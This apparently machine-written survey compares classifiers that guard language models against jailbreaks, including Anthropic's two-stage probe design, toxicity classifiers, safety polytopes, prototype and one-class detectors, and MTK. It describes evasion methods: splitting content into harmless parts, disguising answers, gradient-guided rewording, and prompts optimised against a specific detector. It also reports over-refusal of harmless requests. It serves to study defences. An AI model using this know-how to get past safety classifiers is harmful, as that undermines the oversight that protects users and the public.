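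The highest-scoring reports mostly used innocent-sounding rewordings, or very long answers that happened to contain points on the marking scheme. If a reworded question really is innocent, answering it is correct and the error is in the marking. None of the successful attacks used well-known jailbreaks that keep the request openly harmful. The remaining failures therefore seem to lie close to the true boundary, but the system refused 44% of its traffic, so its results are weak evidence of what a usable system would let through.

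### Judging an answer together with its request

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reported two weaknesses in the first design after further testing. Attackers could split harmful content into parts that each looked harmless, or get the model to disguise its answer. Some disguised answers made sense only to someone who had read the request.

A classifier that sees only the answer can't completely fix the second weakness, because the same words can be harmless after one request and harmful after another. Cunningham and colleagues therefore introduced an exchange classifier, which reads the request and then keeps judging the conversation as the answer is generated. Their existing request classifier worked well in this role without special training, but checking answers with this larger model increased the system's compute use by 50%.

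Disguises also make the guarded model less capable. Two attacks of this general kind reduced Claude Opus 4's accuracy on difficult science questions from 74.2% to 49% in one case and 32.3% in the other. The gap between the two suggests attackers could find disguises that reduce accuracy less.

### A cheap first stage

To reduce compute, Cunningham and colleagues put a smaller classifier in front of the main one to screen every conversation and pass on only the suspicious ones. If the smaller classifier uses a third as much compute as the main one and passes on 10% of traffic, the two together use 1/3 + 0.1, or about 43%, of the compute needed to run the main classifier on every conversation. Many false alarms from the smaller classifier are tolerable because the main classifier makes the final decision.

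In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues had already identified a weakness in this arrangement. Requests that the first stage classifies as safe never reach the stronger classifier, so an attacker needs to fool only the weaker one. Ball, Gluch, Goldwasser and others proved a more general limit on weak filters, which Gluch and colleagues summarise in their lecture notes. Under cryptographic assumptions, someone can build a malicious model and matching prompts that an input filter much weaker than the model can't distinguish from ordinary prompts. This doesn't show that any given, honestly trained model is breakable.

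The final version uses a linear probe as its first stage. The probe computes a score at every token of the conversation from the activations of all layers, joined into one long list. Because Claude has already computed the activations, the probe adds almost no computation. In an example with an open model, a probe uses about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with 8 billion for a small separate language model.

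Training such a probe is awkward because each label describes a whole conversation. A harmful conversation and a harmless one may start with the same sentences, and ordinary training would push the probe towards a 50% probability of harm throughout that shared beginning. Cunningham and colleagues first averaged the scores over 16 tokens, so that one odd word couldn't trigger an alarm. They then weighted the loss at each position in proportion to e raised to the averaged score, so a position with a score of 3 counts about 400 times as much as one with a score of −3. This loss penalises the probe only slightly for treating a harmless beginning as harmless, but heavily for a confident false alarm.

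In about 7,000 exchanges from human testers, roughly 1.4% of attacks got past the probe, only slightly more than got past a separate classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5. The probe flagged more harmless scientific requests, so it was less accurate near the restricted topic. But the two made different mistakes, and averaging their scores worked better than using either alone.

These exchanges were not attacks on the probe itself. Anthropic argues that a model's internal activations are much harder for attackers to manipulate than its answers. But Cunningham, Peng and colleagues warned that probes might do relatively worse under direct attack, partly because they are built into the model that the attacker is already manipulating. In the experiments with Deep SVDD and with jailbreak images, changes to the input moved the internal features a long way, which supports this warning. The people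 who attacked the final system could only send it prompts through an interface, so they couldn't calculate which changes would lower the probe's score.

### Four versions compared

Cunningham and colleagues had people attack four versions, each with eight target questions. They counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it produced answers at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's to more than five of the questions. The table gives compute relative to the first version, which is a newer implementation of the 2025 design.

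| Version | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per 1,000 attempts | Relative cost | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate request and answer classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 0.019 | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.009 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two stages, without a probe | 569,000 | 5 | 0.009 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Final version, with a probe | 198,000 | 1 | 0.005 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

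The paper claims a 40-fold reduction in compute for the final version compared with the exchange classifier, which uses the most compute of the four. Compared with the separate classifiers, the reduction is about 29-fold. Anthropic estimates that the final version adds roughly 1% to the compute used for Claude Opus 4 traffic.

Anthropic also reports that refusals of harmless requests fell by 87%, from 0.38% to 0.05%. The 0.38% comes from the 2025 system, not the newer implementation in the table, which refused only 0.073%. The 0.05% is the share of all requests that the final version would have refused during a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, so it may include some requests it was right to refuse. Both intermediate versions refused a smaller share than the final version.

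Testers spent about 1,736 hours on the final version, and the one serious vulnerability took 30 hours to find. No attack got the model to answer all eight questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model. Four attacks had done so against the separate classifiers, and one against the exchange classifier.

The vulnerability counts are too small to rank the versions reliably. If the first and final versions were equally easy to break, and each attempt had the same independent chance of success, a result at least this favourable to the final version would occur about 15% of the time. The evidence is somewhat stronger for the three newer versions together, for which this probability is just under 5%. The versions also guarded different Claude models, and Anthropic changed the payments and half of the questions partway through.

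A bounty programme can also miss jailbreaks that more determined attackers find. Nobody in the programme found a jailbreak that made the two-stage version without a probe give fully detailed answers to every question, but experts outside it found universal jailbreaks for that version using automated tools and substantial effort.

### Toxicity classifiers and Llama Guard 2

Attackers have had more access in independent tests. In *Towards Inclusive Toxic Content Moderation*, Furniturewala and Zubiaga (2025) attacked toxic-comment classifiers, using the classifiers' gradients to choose small wording changes. They trained two older language models, BERT and RoBERTa, on Jigsaw, a set of human-written comments, and on ToxiGen, a set of machine-generated statements about minority groups.

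The attacks succeeded on between 32.6% and 69.1% of the 7,400 texts tried in each case, which is a serious failure rate for changes that hardly affect the meaning. The paper also reports that accuracy fell from between 78% and 86% to at most 0.21%, but the second figure covers only texts where the attack succeeded, so it had to be close to zero.

The Jigsaw results mostly concern wrongly blocked text. Only 583 of the 7,400 comments were toxic, and the attack on RoBERTa succeeded on 2,415, so at least 76% of the successes were harmless comments that the classifier flagged after the change. One proposed repair was to switch off a single attention head, one of 144 components that pass information between words. This restored 70.4 percentage points of accuracy on the successful attacks, but the repair looks better than it is because part of the gain probably comes from moving the boundary to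 allow more comments, which automatically corrects harmless ones that were wrongly flagged. The head was also the most important one for ordinary classification, and without it, accuracy on a test with equal numbers of toxic and harmless comments fell from 79.9% to 68.3%.

Retraining on adversarial examples worked better for ToxiGen than for Jigsaw. On ToxiGen, it raised accuracy on successful attacks to 45% for BERT and 59% for RoBERTa without lowering accuracy on unaltered text. On Jigsaw, it lowered accuracy on unaltered text by 6 to 11 points. The original classifiers scored almost zero on the adversarial test examples, so these were presumably designed to fool the originals. New attacks designed to fool the retrained classifiers might succeed more often.

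The choice of attack mattered even more for Llama Guard 2. Examples built to fool the smaller classifiers fooled it at most 15% of the time, but attacks that used its own gradients succeeded 80.5% of the time on ToxiGen. A developer who tested it only with examples built for other classifiers would have greatly overestimated its robustness.

These rates aren't comparable with Anthropic's. An attack on a toxicity classifier succeeds if it changes one classification, while Anthropic's testers had to get detailed answers to most of a list of questions without access to the system's gradients.

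### Classifiers on the models of 2026

According to Anthropic's system card for *Claude Fable 5* (2026), the model's cybersecurity classifiers send flagged requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, instead of blocking them. Wrongly flagging a request therefore does less harm, because the user still gets an answer. The rerouting also meant that Fable 5 scored about the same as Opus 4.8 on cybersecurity tests. This shows that the classifiers recognise ordinary cybersecurity tasks, but not that they can detect disguised ones.

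Anthropic seems to have reduced such errors in a later model. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *Claude Opus 5*, a commentary on that model's system card, that the rate at which safety classifiers intervened on a benchmark called FrontierBench fell from 42% to 5%, while measures of adversarial robustness changed little. A higher threshold alone would normally let more attacks through, so the classifiers may now separate allowed and disallowed requests better. Alternatively, the robustness measures may be too coarse to show the loss. According to Anthropic's Transparency Hub, Claude Sonnet 5.5 has the same protections against chemical and biological misuse as Opus 5.

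Real-time classifiers are only one layer of protection. In a 2025 description of its safeguards, Anthropic says it also uses more powerful classifiers offline to look for jailbreaks, and that it exempts some users from blocking. Gaps in coverage can matter more than errors at the boundary. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, citing the company's August 2026 risk report, reports that the filters were off for those chats over eleven months.

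## Describing allowed text instead of detecting harmful text

Constitutional Classifiers learn from examples of both permitted and restricted content. In *Trust The Typical*, Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues (2026) propose describing acceptable use, without restricted examples, and flagging whatever departs from it. They argue that developers who catalogue known harms will always lag behind attackers.

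Several methods describe at least part of the allowed set. The table lists them in order of how much they describe, from least to most.

| Method | What it requires of allowed text | Disallowed examples |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity filter | The words are predictable | Not needed |
| Safety polytope | The model's activations stay within certain limits | Needed to place the limits |
| Prototype distances | The text lies near one of a few typical points | Needed for a second set of points |
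| Detector trained on allowed prompts | The text resembles a large collection of allowed prompts | Not needed for training |
| Generative text classifier | The text is more probable as allowed text than as disallowed text | Needed to model disallowed text |
| List of permitted tasks | The request is for something on the list | Not needed |

### Perplexity filters

A perplexity filter blocks text that a language model predicts badly. For a text of T tokens, x₁ to x_T, the perplexity is

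exp( −(1/T) · Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁) )

Suppose a plain English request has 20 tokens, each with a probability of 1/20 given the tokens before it. Its perplexity is 20. Adding 20 tokens of gibberish, each with a probability of 1/20,000, raises the perplexity to √(20 × 20,000), or about 632. A filter with a threshold of 100 allows the plain request and blocks the one with gibberish. Because perplexity is an average, enough ordinary text can offset a short stretch of gibberish, so the filter also has to check short stretches of a long message separately.

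The filter only checks whether text is readable, and plenty of readable text is disallowed. A message meant to frighten pensioners can be as predictable as a question about bus fares, so both might score 20 and pass. The filter may also block a harmless list of part numbers, or a message in a language the model predicts poorly.

*Detecting Jailbreak Attempts in Clinical Training LLMs Through Automated Linguistic Feature Extraction* (2026) cites evidence that malicious prompts often have unusual perplexity. In *Machine Learning for Detection and Analysis of Novel LLM Jailbreaks*, Hawkins, Pramar and colleagues (2025) note that many automatically generated jailbreaks are incomprehensible, so a filter could remove them, but that other automated methods produce coherent prompts that still work.

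### The safety polytope

A polytope is a region with flat faces, like a cut diamond. Chen, As and Krause (2025), in *Learning Safety Constraints for Large Language Models*, use one to mark out a safe region among a language model's activations. A small network turns the activations at one layer into a list of features f, and the text counts as safe if

φₖ · f ≤ ξₖ for every k from 1 to K

Each of the K constraints is one face, with direction φₖ and position ξₖ. Suppose one feature tracks violence and another tracks fraud, each with a limit of 0.5. A text with the values 0.2 and 0.9 exceeds the fraud limit, so it is unsafe. The actual method trains only on the labels "safe" and "unsafe", without assigning topics to the faces, but some faces come to specialise in particular kinds of harm.

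Training pushes each safe example to satisfy all K constraints by some margin and each unsafe example to break at least one. The training loss does not reward a tight fit around the safe examples, whereas SVDD does so by favouring a small radius. The polytope method is therefore a discriminative classifier whose safe region is a polytope. Where the training data contain no unsafe examples, little determines where the polytope's faces should go.

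The method can also correct the model while it writes. Before each new token, it checks whether the activations are inside the polytope. If they are outside, it searches for the smallest change that brings them back in, measured by the sum of the absolute changes, and the model continues from the altered activations. In the example, this would mean lowering the fraud feature from 0.9 to 0.5.

This steering reduced the average success rate of nine attack methods from 12.92% to 0.26% on Llama2-7B, from 55.77% to 3.25% on Ministral-8B and from 27.57% to 11.81% on Qwen2-1.5B. MMLU scores hardly changed. The training data for each model included prompts from the three attack methods that worked best against it, so the test included some attack methods already used in training.

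As a detector, the polytope was less accurate than a neural network of the same size on all three models, for example 91.2% against 97.3% on Llama2-7B. Chen and colleagues reply that classification accuracy doesn't determine how well steering works. When they used the polytope to refuse requests outright, Ministral's MMLU score fell from 63.4% to 28.5%, evidently because the polytope had put many ordinary exam questions outside the safe region. Steering probably makes such mistakes less visible, because a small shift in the activations doesn't necessarily spoil an answer.

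### Distances to prototypes

Qiu and Li (2026), in *Jailbreak Detection on Large Language Models via Contrastive Prototype Structures*, describe each class by a few typical points. They first train a sentence encoder, a network that turns a text into a list of numbers, to place texts with the same label close together. They then group the harmful and harmless examples separately into clusters and use the centre of each cluster as a prototype. If d_h is the distance from a new text to the nearest harmful prototype and d_a the distance to the nearest harmless one, the estimated probability of harm is

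e^(−d_h/c) / (e^(−d_h/c) + e^(−d_a/c))

where c controls how sharply the score changes.

With c = 0.1, a text at distances d_a = 0.2 and d_h = 0.5 gets a probability of 4.7%. A text at distances of 1.2 and 1.5 gets the same 4.7%, although it resembles neither kind of example. Like a generative classifier, the method therefore fails to distinguish unfamiliar inputs from familiar ones.

Qiu and Li compared the prototypes with a linear classifier on the same encoder. The prototypes were less accurate, with 94.1% against the classifier's 94.4% on WildGuardMix, 95.2% against 95.5% on WildJailbreak, and 80.5% against 82.2% on a set of questions with answers. They needed at least 65.9% fewer labelled examples, but Qiu and Li still used harmful examples to train the encoder, build the prototypes and choose the threshold.

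When each detector was tested on datasets it hadn't been trained on, the prototypes were on average 1.59 percentage points more accurate than the classifier. They wrongly blocked 32.6% of harmless texts, compared with 47.3% for the classifier, but wrongly admitted 26.1% of harmful ones, compared with 16.7%. Much of the difference between the two is therefore a trade of one kind of error for the other. These tests used fixed collections of prompts, so they don't measure how well either detector would withstand an adaptive attack.

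### Detectors trained on allowed prompts alone

Ganguly and colleagues trained their detector, T3, on about 40,000 ordinary prompts and no harmful ones. Three sentence encoders convert each prompt into numbers. For each encoder, T3 computes four measures of how a new prompt relates to the allowed ones, such as whether it falls within the neighbourhood of any of them. A simple model then learns which values are typical of allowed prompts. This model is either a one-class support vector machine, which is closely related to SVDD, or a mixture of normal distributions.

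The table gives AUROC in percent on six sets of harmful prompts. PolyGuard and DuoGuard are conventional guard models.

| Harmful prompts from | T3, support vector machine | T3, mixture | PolyGuard | DuoGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 95.8 | 96.8 | 86.7 | 82.4 |
| JailbreakBench | 86.2 | 75.9 | 79.0 | 68.2 |
| HarmBench | 81.0 | 75.8 | 86.0 | 80.1 |
| MaliciousInstruct | 75.9 | 82.8 | 85.0 | 77.5 |
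| BeaverTails | 60.8 | 72.8 | 80.7 | 85.3 |
| XSTest | 58.0 | 67.9 | 80.1 | 84.2 |

A detector trained without any harmful prompts did surprisingly well on some of these sets, but a guard model had the best score on four of the six. T3 did much better on hate speech and toxic comments, where the support vector machine's AUROC was at least 96% on all six datasets.

The design of the test probably inflates these figures. The harmful prompts came from each benchmark, while the harmless ones came from the same collections as the training data. T3 could therefore score well by recognising that a toxic comment from social media isn't written like an instruction to a chatbot. It also scored above 99% on violations of company rules about programming and human resources, but it would have done so by flagging every message about human resources. The same doubt applies to its steady results across 14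 languages. Ganguly and colleagues trained it on English prompts, so a harmless question in Korean might look as unfamiliar as a toxic one.

T3 failed when allowed and disallowed text came from the same source. On a dataset of paired answers, one chosen and one rejected, its AUROC was about 50%, and the other methods did no better. Ganguly and colleagues attribute this to the data, because many chosen answers contained profanity and the two answers in a pair were often nearly identical. But a classifier also has to separate closely matched texts with different labels near the true boundary. Ganguly and colleagues recommend using T3 to catch unusual prompts and leaving the close cases to a model that can reason about intent.

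T3 separated one unseen type of jailbreak, harmful requests disguised as study questions, from ordinary prompts with an AUROC of 98%. But detectors trained on harmful examples can also recognise new types. Hawkins and colleagues trained a classifier on ordinary prompts and all but one type of jailbreak, then tested it on the type they had left out. It missed between 0% and 8% of these jailbreaks, depending on which of five types was left out. Another classifier, which was only moderately accurate, had sorted most of the prompts by type, so the training data may have included some examples of the left-out type.

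### Unfamiliar but harmless prompts

The opposite error is blocking harmless prompts because they are unusual. On the over-refusal benchmark OR-Bench, T3 reached an AUROC of 93.4%, about the same as DuoGuard's 93.1%. If Ganguly and colleagues again took the harmless prompts from ordinary collections, this result is little evidence of how T3 handles harmless prompts that look alarming.

*Rethinking Jailbreak Detection of Large Vision Language Models with Representational Contrastive Scoring* fitted a simple detector to LLaVA's activations on 414 harmless inputs and measured how far new inputs lay from them. The AUROC was 99.4% against jailbreaks from three other datasets, compared with 95.5% for JailDAM, an earlier detector that also learned only from harmless inputs. This test can be misleading because its harmless inputs were the remaining fifth of the collection that supplied the 414. The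 paper found that, on new kinds of harmless input, such detectors mistake unfamiliar inputs for malicious ones and reject many legitimate requests.

The paper's remedy was to add disallowed examples. Its final detectors subtract an input's distance to the nearest malicious examples from its distance to the nearest harmless ones, which approximates the logarithm of p(x | malicious) / p(x | harmless). Distance from the harmless examples no longer counts against an unfamiliar input by itself, because the input may also be far from the malicious ones. This reduces wrongful blocking, but it means the detectors no longer rely on a description of allowed inputs alone.

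### Generative text classifiers

A generative text classifier models allowed text in the most detail, because it assigns a probability to every token. Developers put the label in front of each training text and train a language model to predict the tokens that follow. To classify a new text x, they run the model once with each label y and compare

log p(y) + Σ log p(xₜ | y, x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

Small differences in token probability compound over the length of a request. If the tokens of a 50-token request have a typical probability of 10% after the label "allowed" and 8% after "disallowed", the whole text is about 70,000 (1.25⁵⁰) times as probable after "allowed". As with image classifiers, a confident answer may therefore rest on many weak clues that an attacker could reverse.

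Kasa, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Generative or Discriminative?*, compared such a generative classifier with a discriminative one on nine datasets, including news, film reviews and hate speech. They trained all their models from scratch, in three sizes, on anywhere from 128 examples to the full dataset. With 12 layers, the generative classifier did better when training examples were scarce, but its advantage shrank as the data grew. With a single layer, only the discriminative classifier kept improving with more data.

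They tested random noise rather than an attack, deleting random tokens or replacing them with random ones until performance fell by 10%. Among the 12-layer models trained on all the data, the discriminative classifier reached that point when 51.1% of the tokens were deleted or 32.2% were replaced. The generative classifier reached it at 37.8% deleted or 28.9% replaced. A text diffusion model tolerated slightly more noise than either, but it classified by filling in a hidden label after the text, so its result doesn't test the comparison of likelihoods.

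The generative classifier was therefore less robust to random noise than the discriminative one. But robustness to random noise is a poor predictor of robustness to deliberate attacks, so the experiment doesn't show which classifier would resist an attacker better. The datasets also contained no jailbreaks.

### Attackers who know the detector

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) come closest to running the missing test in *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics*. They attacked the safety polytope, three other detectors and their own method, MTK, with prompts optimised against each detector.

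MTK compares each new prompt with 800 harmless and 800 harmful reference prompts at every layer of the language model. At each layer, it ranks all 1,600 references by their distance from the new prompt and averages the ranks of the ten nearest harmless ones. This average is 5.5 if the ten closest references are all harmless, and 15.5 if the ten closest are harmful and the next ten are harmless. The averages across layers form a sequence, and an outlier detector trained only on sequences from harmless prompts flags unusual ones. MTK needs examples of plainly harmful requests, but not of jailbreaks.

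The table gives percentages for each detector under the attack adapted to it. An attack fully succeeds if it gets a harmful answer and escapes detection.

| Detector | Detected, Llama2-7B | Detected, Vicuna-7B | Fully successful, Llama2-7B | Fully successful, Vicuna-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HiddenDetect (similarity to a refusal direction) | 4 | 0 | 78 | 90 |
| Safety polytope | 0 | 0 | 62 | 92 |
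| HSF (classifier on last-layer activations) | 28 | 0 | 48 | 90 |
| GradSafe (gradients) | 12 | 0 | 50 | 81 |
| MTK | 76 | 85 | 17 | 13 |

The polytope detected nothing on either model. Zhang and colleagues explain that an attacker can satisfy every constraint in a space with so many dimensions and still have plenty of freedom. They tested the polytope only as a detector, so its steering might work better.

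MTK also rarely blocked harmless prompts that contained alarming words. On Llama2-7B, it wrongly blocked 2% of them and caught 95% of ordinary optimised jailbreaks. A quarter of its harmless references were these kinds of prompts, which gave it an advantage. When Zhang and colleagues added such prompts to the polytope's training data, its rate of wrongful blocking fell from 3% to 1%, but its detection rate fell from 73% to 41%.

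Ranks change in jumps, so the attack on MTK had to follow a smooth approximation of them. An attack with a better approximation might succeed more often and reduce MTK's lead. Earlier defences that looked strong against their designers' own adaptive attacks later failed. MTK also relies on harmful references, so its result doesn't show what a description of allowed prompts could achieve by itself.

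There is no good evidence that describing allowed text protects a language model better than detecting harmful text, because no matched test has compared them under adaptive attack. In such a test, two detectors protecting the same language model would learn from the same allowed examples, and one would also learn from disallowed examples. Both would wrongly block the same share of unfamiliar harmless prompts, and attackers would have equal access to each.

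### Lists of permitted tasks

The case for describing allowed text is stronger when the allowed set is small. Suppose a library's assistant may discuss only opening hours, renewals and reservations. Its developers can collect examples of nearly every kind of allowed request and don't have to imagine every harmful one. A request for a soup recipe is disallowed because it falls outside those three topics.

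Blocking unfamiliar requests also does less harm here. If 1,000 unfamiliar messages reach a general chatbot and 5 are disallowed, blocking them all stops 995 allowed messages. If 1,000 unfamiliar messages reach the library's assistant and 900 are off its list, blocking them all stops only 100 allowed messages, and those readers can ask a librarian instead.

Ganguly and colleagues report a test of this kind in which the allowed set was mathematical problems and solutions. Nearly all methods were close to perfect at recognising text about philosophy, literature or cooking as outside that set. Even detectors that had failed badly on harmful prompts did well. But those texts were off topic, and nobody had written them to look like mathematics.

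A short list doesn't remove the true boundary either. A reader may ask which of their books are due back, but not which books a neighbour has borrowed. Both requests concern loans and may differ by only one name, so a detector that only checks the topic would allow both. The assistant needs to check separately who is asking, which an ordinary login can do.

Developers can avoid a learned boundary if they don't accept free text. A library system that accepts only a card number and one of three commands can check every input exactly, so an attacker has no classifier to fool. If users can make requests in their own words, the system has to decide which requests match the three commands, and this reintroduces a learned boundary.
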